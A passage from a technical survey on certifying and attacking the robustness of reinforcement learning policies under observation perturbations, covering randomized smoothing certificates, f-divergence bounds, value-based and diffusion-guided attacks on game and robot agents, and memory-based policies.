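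*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) avoids this problem by counting each noisy copy of the observation as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value. The vote shares, which always lie between 0 and 1, replace $q_1$ and $q_2$. With shares of 90% and 10% and $\sigma = 0.2$, the radius is 0.256.

The agent can only estimate the averages from samples, so the certificate needs a margin for sampling error, which CROP computes with Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence in each average, the margin is 0.012, which lowers the radius in the first example from 0.052 to 0.046. With 100 samples the margin is 0.12, so the intervals for the two actions overlap and there is no certificate. The chances of a false certificate also add up over the steps of an episode, so certifying all 1,000 steps together with 95% confidence requires much higher confidence at each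 step.

CROP evaluates policies from nine training methods. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the policy trained by RadialRL, a method that minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, had the largest radii at every noise level $\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ did not help policies from standard training, training with Gaussian noise or simple adversarial training. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues' training with convex relaxation did best. The radii in Pong rose and fell periodically under every training method, and were large at moments such as when the ball was flying towards the paddle.

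### Searching over possible action changes

CROP also turns step-wise radii into an episode certificate that can hold even if some steps fail. Replacing the second-best action in the formula with the third-best gives the radius within which the agent takes one of its two best actions. Repeating this for each lower-ranked action gives, for any error size $\epsilon$, a complete list of the actions that an adversary might induce in a state.

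In a deterministic environment, each of these actions leads to one next state. The algorithm follows every possible action from every state it reaches, which produces a tree of episodes. The highest total cost in the tree is an upper bound on the attacked cost. The algorithm then raises $\epsilon$ to the next value at which some state gains another possible action and extends the tree from there.

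For instance, suppose an agent's clean episode costs 2, and the radii at its three steps are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08. The cost stays at 2 for errors of up to 0.02. With errors of up to 0.03, the adversary can change the second action. If the new branch costs 5 and its remaining states have radii above 0.03, the certified cost is 5. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same would give no useful bound here.

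The tree can grow exponentially. With two possible actions at every step, 20 steps give about a million episodes and 50 steps give about $10^{15}$. CROP prunes branches and reuses earlier results, but the search is practical only if most steps have a large radius. In Freeway, the certified result exactly matched that of a gradient attack over a wide range of error sizes. In Pong, the search gave useful certificates only for small $\epsilon$ and small $\sigma$.

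### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certify the outcome of an episode without certifying any single action. Their smoothed policy draws one noise vector at each step and acts on the noisy observation, so it needs no more computation than the original policy. Its action distribution is

$$\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s+\Delta)\big].$$

Take any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as reaching the goal, and let its probability with clean inputs be at least $p$. Then against every adversary with an episode budget of $B$,

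$$\Pr(\text{outcome under attack}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

Neither the network nor the environment has to be smooth, and the environment need not be Markov. The actions can be discrete or continuous.

With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $B = 0.1$, the bound is $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5) \approx 0.783$. The shift is half a standard deviation, for which TV is 0.197, so TV alone gives a weaker bound of $0.9 - 0.197 = 0.703$. The difference is larger for reliable agents. At $p = 0.999$, policy smoothing guarantees 0.995 and TV only 0.802, because the TV bound subtracts the largest change in probability that any event can have, and the probability of an almost certain event cannot change that much.

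Small errors at every step quickly use up an episode budget. An adversary that can make an error of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps needs a budget of $B = 0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.316$, and the bound for $p = 0.9$ falls to about 0.38. With images, a single frame can exhaust this budget, because an error of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 by 84 image has a Euclidean length of 0.33.

### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

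If the adversary fixed all its perturbations in advance, the bound would follow from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The noise over the whole episode is one long Gaussian vector, and the attack would shift its centre by at most $B$. By the lemma, among all events with probability $p$ under the clean distribution, the least likely one under the attacked distribution consists of the points where the ratio of attacked to clean density is lowest. For two Gaussians with the same spread, these points form a half-space, which has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$ after a shift of size $B$.

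A real adversary can adapt. The agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it drew, and the adversary can choose the next perturbation accordingly. The noisy observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound holds anyway:

1. A randomising adversary is no stronger than the best deterministic one, because at each step at least one of its possible choices does as much harm as the average.
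2. In the worst case, the adversary may as well use up its remaining budget at the last step.
3. Given everything that has happened so far, the remaining noise is Gaussian and has the same spread in every direction. Only the combined length of the last two perturbations therefore matters. A single perturbation of that length at the earlier step, along the first coordinate, does the same harm.
4. Repeating this merger moves the whole budget to the first coordinate of the first observation, which leaves two ordinary Gaussians with centres $B$ apart.

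The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the task, because in some games an attacker can reach it by using the whole perturbation budget $B$ on the first observation. Suppose an episode has one step, and the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation falls below a threshold, which happens with probability $p$ when there is no attack. Raising that coordinate by $B$ lowers the chance of winning to exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$. In Pong, using the whole budget on the first observation would be a poor strategy.

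The lemma also strengthens a certificate in CROP, which bounds percentiles of a smoothed policy's total reward when the input can be perturbed by at most $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. The median total reward under attack is at least the $\Phi(-\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$ quantile of the total reward without an attack. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $H = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, this is roughly the 6th percentile. CROP's proof assumes a fixed sequence of perturbations, but the bound also holds for adaptive adversaries because its formula is the same as Kumar and colleagues' with $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$.

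CROP's other bound, on the mean, comes from a Lipschitz constant and is much looser. This is partly because the constant, about $0.8/\sigma$ times the range of rewards, is twice the value that follows from TV.

### From probabilities to expected costs

To bound an expected cost, one applies the theorem to the outcome "the total cost exceeds $x$" for every $x$. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is the integral of these probabilities, so

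$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost under attack}] \le \int_0^\infty \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr(\text{clean cost} > x)\big) + B/\sigma\Big)\,dx,$$

where the integral stops at the largest possible cost.

Suppose an episode has cost 0 with probability 0.90, cost 1 with probability 0.09 and cost 10 with probability 0.01. The expected cost is 0.19. With $B/\sigma = 0.5$, an attack can raise the probability of a nonzero cost from 0.10 to at most 0.217, and the probability of a cost of 10 from 0.01 to at most 0.034. The expected cost under attack is therefore at most $0.217 + 9 \times 0.034 \approx 0.52$. The TV bound is $0.19 + 10 \times 0.197 = 2.16$.

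The clean probabilities are estimated from sampled episodes, and a large budget magnifies the sampling error. Suppose an agent never fails in 10,000 clean episodes, and $B$ is twice $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to bound the whole distribution of rewards at once. At 99% confidence, this gives an upper limit of 0.016 on the clean failure probability, and the bound on the failure probability under attack is then 0.45. A confidence limit computed for the clean failure probability alone is about 0.0005, which lowers the bound under attack to 0.09. For pole balancing, Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of surviving to each step separately, which gives slightly better certificates.

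### Experiments with policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a mountain with continuous actions, a single round of Pong, and 250 steps of Freeway. They added noise both during training and afterwards, and based each certificate on 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Most of the agents used several recent frames at once. The adversary could alter each frame only when it first appeared, and the altered frame stayed in the agent's memory.

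To attack the agents, they wrote an algorithm that saves its budget for steps where the Q-network predicts that a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In CartPole and one-round Pong, unprotected agents performed worse under this attack than the certificates guarantee for smoothed agents under any attack. A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less harm than the certificates allow. The certificates may be loose for these games, or the attack may be weak because the adversary can't predict which noise the agent will draw.

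The certificates were useless for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The theorem covers games in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, but a mistake in one round of Pong has little effect on the next. Suppose an agent wins each of 25 rounds with probability 0.9, and the adversary has a budget of $0.5\sigma$ for each round. The combined budget is $0.5\sigma\sqrt{25} = 2.5\sigma$, and the certified chance of winning any one round is only 0.11, because the adversary might use the whole budget in that round. But it can't do that in all 25 rounds, and if it spreads the budget evenly over independent rounds, the chance of winning each one remains at least 0.783.

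Each certificate also takes a fair amount of computation. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, running 10,000 episodes of one-round Pong takes about an hour on one graphics card, and running 10,000 full games takes 11 to 13 hours. The same episodes can be used for every budget $B$, but a new network or noise level requires new ones.

### f-divergence certificates

The possible effects of an attack on a whole episode form a complicated set of distributions. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, replace this set with a larger and simpler one, which contains every distribution $Q$ over episodes within an f-divergence $\rho$ of the clean distribution $P$. The maximum expected cost over the larger set is at least as high as the true worst case, so it is a valid upper bound. Written for a total cost $C$, it is

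$$\max_{D_f(Q\|P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \min_{\nu > 0,\ \eta}\left\{\eta + \nu\rho + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{C-\eta}{\nu}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

The right side replaces the left side's problem over infinitely many distributions with a convex problem in two unknowns, $\nu$ and $\eta$, however long the episode is. Its expectation involves only clean runs of the smoothed policy. Every choice of $\nu$ and $\eta$ gives a valid bound, though not always the best one. Mu and colleagues therefore choose the two values from 1,000 episodes, estimate the expectation from 10,000 new ones, and add a margin for 99% confidence.

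The value of $\rho$ depends on the divergence. For Gaussian noise and a Euclidean budget $B$, KL gives $\rho = B^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, the maximum of $Q(E) - \lambda P(E)$ over events $E$ for a parameter $\lambda \ge 1$. It equals TV at $\lambda = 1$. For an outcome with a clean probability of 0.9 and $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed probabilities under attack are as follows.

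| Bound | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 0.316$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL with Pinsker's inequality | 0.650 | 0.109 |
| KL with the convex problem | 0.722 | 0.232 |
| TV | 0.703 | 0.329 |
| Hockey-stick with the best $\lambda$ | 0.783 | 0.382 |

The last row equals the policy smoothing bound. The best $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two densities at the edge of the half-space in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. This ratio is about 1.7 for the smaller budget.

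In Mu and colleagues' experiments, the certificates for CartPole and Freeway were tighter than those from policy smoothing, particularly at large budgets. They argue that their method is at least as tight in theory, because policy smoothing divides the range of rewards at a finite number of thresholds. But if the distribution of clean costs is known exactly, no valid certificate that uses only this distribution and $B/\sigma$ can be tighter than the integral above. In a one-step game where the cost rises with the first coordinate of the noisy observation, shifting that coordinate by $B$ attains the integral exactly. Any improvement over policy smoothing must therefore come from the thresholds or the treatment of sampling error. Sampling error matters most when $B/\sigma$ is large, which fits their finding that the gap between the two methods shrinks as $\sigma$ grows.

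The framework also covers other perturbations. When the sum of absolute errors is limited, Mu and colleagues use TV. Their printed formula, $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma^2 - 1)$, is wrong because it gives 0.32 rather than 0 for an error of zero. The correct formula is $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$. When an adversary can alter a limited number of actions, they make the agent deliberately take a wrong action with some probability, so that a few forced errors change the distribution of its behaviour less. In CartPole, a higher probability of deliberate errors made the agent more robust to this attack.

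### Risk-averse certificates

Two policies with the same expected cost can differ in how often they fail badly. Li and colleagues extend the f-divergence method to a risk-averse objective. In terms of a total cost $C$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C),$$

where a larger $\theta > 0$ means more aversion to risk and the approximation holds for small $\theta$. A policy that always costs 1 has a risk-averse cost of 1. A policy that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has the same mean, but at $\theta = 0.2$ its risk-averse cost is 2.47. To certify this objective, they solve the same convex problem with $e^{\theta C}$ in place of $C$, then take the logarithm and divide by $\theta$.

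To calculate $\rho$, they assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. They argue that the first perturbation affects everything that follows, but that alone does not rule out a stronger attack spread over several steps. For a Euclidean budget, the assumption is harmless because, however an adaptive adversary divides its budget $B$, the f-divergence between attacked and clean episodes is at most that of a single shift by $B$. The same bound also covers a budget on the sum of absolute errors, because the Euclidean length never exceeds that sum.

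The assumption does matter for other norms that their framework includes, though their experiments use only the two cases where it is harmless. If the budget limits the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers, an adversary who spreads the error over 10,000 steps can reach a Euclidean length ten times as large as by putting it all into one coordinate of one step.

Their printed formula for the hockey-stick limit is also wrong, because the term $\log\lambda/(2B)$ should be $\sigma\log\lambda/B$. The printed limit is correct when $\sigma = 0.5$ or $\lambda = 1$ and too small otherwise, so a certificate that used it could overstate the guarantee.

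Li and colleagues trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and compared their certificates. Moderate risk aversion generally improved the certificates, even those for the ordinary expected reward, and helped most at large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the certificates worse. In a simulated spacecraft landing with $\sigma = 0.05$, the bounds improved as the training parameter (their $\beta$, which is $-\theta$) went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$, and fell at $-0.8$.

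A third task, machine maintenance, helps explain the pattern. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10, an early repair costs 2, and a repair in the last stage of wear costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy has a lower threshold. With a threshold of 8, misreading a wear of 8.5 as 7.9 postpones an urgent repair, while with a threshold of 5, the reading would have to fall below 5 to do so. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for many unnecessary repairs.

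### The smoothed policy and the deployed policy

The main objection to all these smoothing certificates is that they cover only the smoothed policy, so they don't apply to an agent that runs the original network without noise. Smoothing can also make an agent perform much worse when nobody is attacking it.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), four agents share one network and have to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid, each seeing only the 5 by 5 cells around it. With clean inputs, the unsmoothed policies from ordinary training and from the two recommended robust training methods had success rates of 95% to 97%. Smoothing at $\sigma = 0.10$ reduced clean success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the unsmoothed policies and uses the certified radius only to compare how smooth they are.

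Even for the smoothed policies, the certified radii are small compared with the attacks in the study. An observation has 75 coordinates, so an attack that changes each by up to 0.20 can reach a Euclidean length of 1.73. The best deployed policy had an average certified radius of 0.141. With 500 noise samples at the chosen confidence level, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 0.22, even if every sample leads to the same action.

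Without a certificate, the only evidence of the deployed policy's robustness comes from attacks, and their results can differ widely. Against the ordinary policy, a one-step gradient attack that could change each coordinate by at most 0.20 reduced the success rate to 2.5%. A ten-step attack with the same limit, repeated from five random starts, reduced it only to 72.5%.

One reply to the objection is to train the smoothed policy to perform well with noise and then deploy it. Sun, Gao and Weng argue that earlier smoothed agents lose so much reward because researchers add the noise only after training. This is true of CROP, but Kumar and colleagues trained with noise. For discrete actions, Sun, Gao and Weng put a second network in front of a trained Q-network and train the second network to remove the noise while preserving the Q-values. For continuous actions, they train the policy under smoothing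 from the start and use the median action over noisy copies. With clean inputs, their discrete agent scored 20.4 out of 21 in Pong and 34.0 in Freeway. Across the two kinds of agent, reward under the strongest attack averaged 2.16 times that of earlier smoothed agents.

High clean performance under smoothing is therefore possible, at least in these games, but it doesn't make the certificates cover larger attacks. Sun, Gao and Weng also found that ordinary gradient attacks made smoothed agents look more robust than they were. Their new attack searches for a perturbation while adding the same kind of noise that the agent adds. When each pixel could change by at most 0.05, it reduced their agent's Freeway score from 34.0 to 6.6, while an ordinary gradient attack reduced it only to 32.0. In the driving game RoadRunner, the new attack reduced the score from 47,480 to 0. On an image of 84 by 84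 pixels, a certified radius would have to reach 4.2 to cover every attack within the 0.05 limit.

Ahmed's results only partly support another reply, that the radius is still a useful indicator of robustness for the unsmoothed policy. Robust training raised the average radius from 0.088 to about 0.14 and success in the worst attack setting from 2.5% to between 59% and 78%. But the largest radius, 0.207, belonged to a policy that Ahmed trained to imitate a robust one while maximising the radius. Without smoothing, that policy succeeded in 57.5% of cases with clean inputs and in 0.8% under the worst attack.

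## Why an insensitive policy is not always a robust one

A policy is insensitive if its action distribution changes little when the observation changes, and robust if its expected cost stays low under attack. The bounds guarantee that a small enough change in the action distribution causes only a small gap between the expected costs with and without the attack. An insensitive policy can still have a high cost under attack if its cost was already high without one. A large change in the action distribution also need not raise the cost.

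A car that always steers left has zero sensitivity. Attacks on its readings can't change its cost, but only because it drives just as badly with correct readings and soon hits something. A sensitive policy can also have a cost gap of zero. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and passes on the left if its reading is below two metres and on the right otherwise. Near two metres, a tiny error can make it switch sides. The TV between its action distributions with and without the error is then 1, but its cost stays the same.

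### Attacks that leave the cost unchanged

By the performance difference lemma, an attack leaves the expected cost unchanged if the attacked agent's actions have an average advantage of zero in every state it visits. This is true if the attack doesn't change the action distribution, or if it only moves probability between actions with the same Q-value, as for the car that can pass on either side.

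A policy whose action distribution never changes is usually useless. Suppose the car's reading can be anything from 0 to 4 metres, with an error of up to 0.1 metres. If no permitted error changes the action distribution, the distribution is the same at 0 and 0.1 metres, at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and so on up to 4, so the policy ignores the reading.

A policy that random noise leaves unchanged must also ignore its input, if there are finitely many observations and repeated noise can turn any of them into any other. The attacked policy's action probabilities are averages of the original policy's probabilities over noisy observations. If the noise leaves the policy unchanged, then at the observation where the policy is most likely to take an action, such as steering left, the average must equal that highest probability. This is possible only if the policy is just as likely to steer left at every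 observation that the noise can produce from there. The same argument applies to each of those observations, and repeating it eventually covers all observations, so the probability of steering left is the same everywhere.

A useful policy can still have zero sensitivity in the states it visits if states that require different actions are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, because no permitted observation could then come from both. Some video games meet this condition for small $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent that scores the maximum of 21, with every action it takes certified against pixel changes of up to 1/255. A robot's joint angles and speeds, however, vary continuously, so a good policy has to change its action between some neighbouring states. The cost gap then depends on how much worse the neighbouring state's action is.

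### An example with no optimal policy

The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues shows how much the best policy under attack can differ from the best policy for clean observations. The states form a cycle, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the next one. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. (The printed list of transitions contains small errors, but the published values fit this version.) The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states. The discounted rewards under the worst attack are as follows:

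| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies, including the best one for clean observations, choose different actions depending on the observation. The adversary can always show these policies a state that triggers the unrewarded action, so they earn nothing. The other two ignore the observation, and each does worse than the coin flip from at least one state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a given random one from every state, but this is not always true under attack.

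The same example has no optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. The policy that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3, so an optimal policy would have to earn 100 from them too. Since the adversary can show any observation in those states, the policy would have to stay whatever it observes. But then it would earn 0 from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50.

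The adversary rules out a single policy that is best from every state, but there is a best policy if the starting state is known. The adversary can always show the same observation, so no memoryless policy can beat the best one that ignores its observations. Starting from state 1, the best choice is to stay with a probability of about 0.9 at every step, which earns about 60.7. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying is best and earns 66.7 on average. More generally, with finitely many states and actions, a best policy exists for any fixed distribution of starting states, because the worst-case cost varies continuously with the policy's probabilities.

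Memory helps much more than randomness here. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move on once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 without any observations.

### The largest action change and the largest loss

The maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the action distribution most. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared it with their Robust Sarsa attack, which takes the consequences of actions into account. They first train a network to estimate the frozen policy's Q-function, with a penalty that keeps the estimates from changing sharply between similar actions, since sharp changes would give the search misleading gradients. The attack then looks for an observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated reward in the true state.

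Sun and colleagues later tested a learned attacker with two parts, a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the action distribution in each state, and the actor uses gradients to find the permitted observation that pushes it furthest that way. The table gives the average episode rewards of undefended agents on simulated robots.

| Study and task | Clean | Random noise | Largest action change | Lowest estimated value | Director and actor |
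|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Walker2d | 4,619 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 160 |
| Sun and colleagues, Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 804 |
| Sun and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −356 |
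| Sun and colleagues, Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −2,580 |

In 2020 experiments, an attack that maximized the change in the agent's actions reduced the Walker2d agent's reward by only 3%, no more than random noise did, while a value-based attack reduced it by 80%. Anyone who tested this agent with only the first attack would have called it robust. For Humanoid, the two attacks reduced reward by almost the same amount.

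The Walker2d result deserves some caution, however. Sun and colleagues attacked agents released by Zhang and colleagues, using the same budget for Walker2d, and found that the attack that maximizes the action change reduced the reward by 36%, compared with 33% for random noise. The ranking of the attacks is more stable than the sizes of the losses, and the value-based attack does more harm than the action-change attack in all seven rows.

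Estimated value helps an attacker only if the attack uses it correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for an observation resembling a bad state. The Walker2d agent's reward under this attack was 4,589, because a policy can respond well to a state that looks bad.

Theory partly supports the attack that seeks the largest action change. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest adversary always pushes the action distribution as far as it can in some direction. But the attack can choose the wrong direction, as they show with a two-step problem. The following numbers satisfy that problem's conditions. A robot at a fork takes a bridge or a detour with probability 0.5 each. The detour earns 8. On the bridge, the robot steps correctly with probability 0.9 and earns 10, and otherwise earns 0, so the bridge is worth 9 on average. An attack can shift the probabilities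 by up to 0.1 at the fork and by up to 0.2 on the bridge.

On the bridge, the attack lowers the chance of a correct step to 0.7, so the expected reward of taking the bridge falls to 7. The strongest adversary pushes the robot towards the bridge at the fork, which gives an expected reward of $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 8 = 7.4$. Pushing it towards the detour, which is the worse choice without an attack, gives 7.6. Both attacks change the action distribution by the same TV distance in every state. If the attack could raise the probability of the detour by 0.11 instead of 0.1, the largest change in the action distribution would be the less harmful one.

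The learned attacker also did more harm than the largest action change in Sun and colleagues' Atari tests. In Boxing, the largest change lowered a score of 96 only to 95, while the learned attacker lowered it to 19. But this agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the search maximised the change in a softmax of the Q-values, which the agent never samples from. Agents that sample their actions provide a fairer test. In Pong, the largest change lowered such an agent's score from 20 to 18, and the learned attacker lowered it to −13. In Seaquest, the largest change was also very damaging, lowering the score from 1,752 to 46.

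An attack that maximizes the change in the agent's action can even match a learned attacker. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) attacked ordinary HalfCheetah agents whose discounted reward was 421 with clean inputs. With a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, the maximum-change attack reduced this reward by 85 and the learned director-and-actor attack reduced it by 83. With a budget of 0.20, the reductions were 304 and 399. The maximum-change attack is a useful test that takes little compute, but surviving it is weak evidence of robustness.

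### Budgets that depend on the loss

All these attacks allow the same amount of error in every input coordinate and every state. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of an error on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 inputs, depended heavily on which input was changed. The reward was 3,548 without errors. Adding 0.4 to the torso angle barely changed it (3,584), but the same error reduced it to 1,094 when added to the robot's height and to 415 when added to the torso's angular velocity. Each test added a constant error to a single input, so the results show differences between inputs but not the worst case.

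A fixed budget also says little about the loss to expect from a given policy. On HalfCheetah, a budget of 0.15 cost the ordinary agents up to 321 of their 421 in discounted reward, but cost agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' regularizer less than 10. Chen and colleagues therefore reverse the usual procedure. They fix a tolerable loss $\beta$ and look for the largest errors $r_i(s)$, one for each input coordinate $i$ in each state $s$, that keep the worst-case loss within it:

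$$\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_\nu\big\{J(\pi_\nu) - J(\pi)\big\} \le \beta.$$

The performance difference lemma gives the loss exactly, but only in terms of the states that the attacked agent visits, which depend on the unknown attack. The method uses the clean policy's states instead and adds a penalty, $\alpha$ times the KL between the attacked and clean action distributions. A second-order approximation then leads to the formula

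$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i(s)$ is the rate at which the expected advantage changes as input $i$ moves away from its true value. $M_i(s)$ is an upper bound on the curvature, including the penalty, and the constant $\kappa$ is chosen so that the average estimated loss equals the tolerance. An input therefore gets a small budget in states where the actions quickly get worse as its error grows.

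With the penalty and a tolerance of 20, the ordinary HalfCheetah agents lost at most 17 under four kinds of attack, compared with 285 without the penalty. As with the robot beside a ledge, advantages averaged over clean states miss the harm in states that an agent reaches only when attacked.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance,

$$\frac{\gamma^2 \max|A^\pi|^2}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

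With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and a largest advantage of 1, this is about 3.3 million, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. They cover 48 combinations of task, training method and tolerance. The largest loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of them and within 1.25 times the tolerance in 85%. Some losses were much larger, such as 106 for the ordinary Walker2d agents with a tolerance of 40. A stronger attack might also push some of the losses that stayed within the tolerance above it.

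A policy can stay within a tolerance on discounted reward and still lose a lot of reward late in an episode. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps into the episode has a weight of only 0.007. With a tolerance of 40, the ordinary Hopper agents lost at most 21 in discounted reward, but their undiscounted episode reward fell from 3,472 to 2,490.

### Perturbations that change the meaning of an image

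A fixed norm ball also leaves out errors that change what an image shows. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 15/255 makes the image noisy but leaves the pedestrian visible. Erasing the pedestrian changes far fewer pixels, but by much more than this limit.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this second kind, called SHIFT. It produces a plausible next frame with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. As the model generates the frame, the gradient of the Q-function steers it towards an image that makes the agent take an action that is bad in the true state. One version of the attack continues the true history and might remove the pedestrian. The other continues the false history the agent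 has already seen and might show the crossing as already behind the car.

In Pong, SHIFT lowered an undefended agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Agents trained to keep their actions unchanged under small pixel errors fell just as low. In Freeway, under the version of SHIFT that continues the true history, the undefended agent scored 1.2 out of 34.1 and two of the trained agents scored about 20. Insensitivity to small errors therefore gave no protection in Pong and partial protection in Freeway.

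The Freeway experiments also recorded how often an attack changed the agent's action. For a deterministic policy, this rate is the average TV over the states visited under attack. The results below are for one defended agent, which uses a diffusion model to clean its observations.

| Perturbation | Steps with a changed action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, up to 15/255 per pixel | 3.2% | 29.0 |
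| Director and actor, up to 15/255 per pixel | 10.3% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT, true history | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT, false history | 51.4% | 10.6 |

The director and actor attack changed three times as many actions as the gradient attack, but the policy earned the same reward under both. Rotating the image changed more actions than SHIFT with the true history but did less harm. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because the averages come from only ten runs and the standard deviation for SHIFT with the true history was 3.2.

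Sun and colleagues also report that SHIFT's images look more realistic than those of other attacks. Part of the evidence is the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal frames that does worse on unusual ones. SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to adjust its images, so we would expect the error to be low. SHIFT also scores better than the attacks with large pixel budgets on separate measures of similarity to the true frame.

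Making the policy less sensitive cannot solve this problem. A car that acts the same with and without a visible pedestrian either always brakes at the crossing or never does. The car needs other information, such as earlier frames. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with enough knowledge of the environment could notice that something is wrong when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. The false history avoids such jumps, but a single true frame would expose it.

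### Policies with memory

An agent that remembers earlier observations can check new ones against them, but an attacker can also corrupt its memory. Suppose a robot reads a sign at the start of a corridor, walks ten steps and then turns left or right as the sign directed. Altering the sign doesn't change the first ten actions, so the sensitivity of the action distribution is zero at the moment of the attack, but the robot later turns the wrong way.

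Treating the robot's memory as part of the state and each memory update as part of the action fixes the measure. The altered sign is then certain to change the pair of action and memory update, so TV is 1 at that step and the TV bounds on the cost gap apply again.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies policies with a finite number of memory nodes, where each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. Given a model of how likely each observation is in each state, the paper finds the largest deviation $\delta$ in these probabilities for which the policy's value is sure to stay above a chosen threshold. The worst-case value cannot rise as $\delta$ grows, so the largest safe $\delta$ can be found by repeatedly halving an interval.

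Whether a policy is robust depends on whether the deviation may change over time. Suppose a robot waits at a dock until its camera reports a red light, then waits until the camera reports a green light, and then enters. The model gives each colour probability 0.5 at every step, so the robot waits four steps on average, and the designer will accept an average of up to five.

If the true probability of red is some fixed $q$, the expected wait is $1/q + 1/(1-q)$, which stays below five as long as $q$ is within about 0.22 of 0.5. If the deviation can depend on the history, each color can be rare while the robot is waiting for it. With a deviation of $\delta$, the expected wait can then reach $2/(0.5-\delta)$, so the largest safe deviation falls to 0.1.

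Kraske and colleagues prove that a history-dependent deviation needs to depend only on the controller's current node, so the calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the problem. Their algorithm for fixed deviations can take exponential time, even though an adversary limited to fixed deviations is weaker. Their implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

Their $\delta$ limits how much the probability of a wrong reading can change, but not how wrong the reading can be, so it can't be compared with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. For example, a camera that reports red instead of green slightly more often than expected has a small $\delta$, even though each of these errors changes the reading completely.

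### Acting on the states that could be true

Instead of reacting weakly to each observation, an agent can ask which true states could have produced it. Everett and colleagues' worst-case Q-values do this for one observation at a time. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Venkatesh and colleagues examine in their 2026 paper, also uses the past to rule out states. The agent keeps a set $M$ of states that fit everything it has observed and done. After observing $\hat{s}$, it chooses

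$$\arg\min_a\ \max_{s \in M \cap B(\hat{s})} Q(s,a),$$

the action whose highest possible cost is lowest. ($B(\hat{s})$ contains the states that could have produced $\hat{s}$ when the permitted errors are symmetric.)

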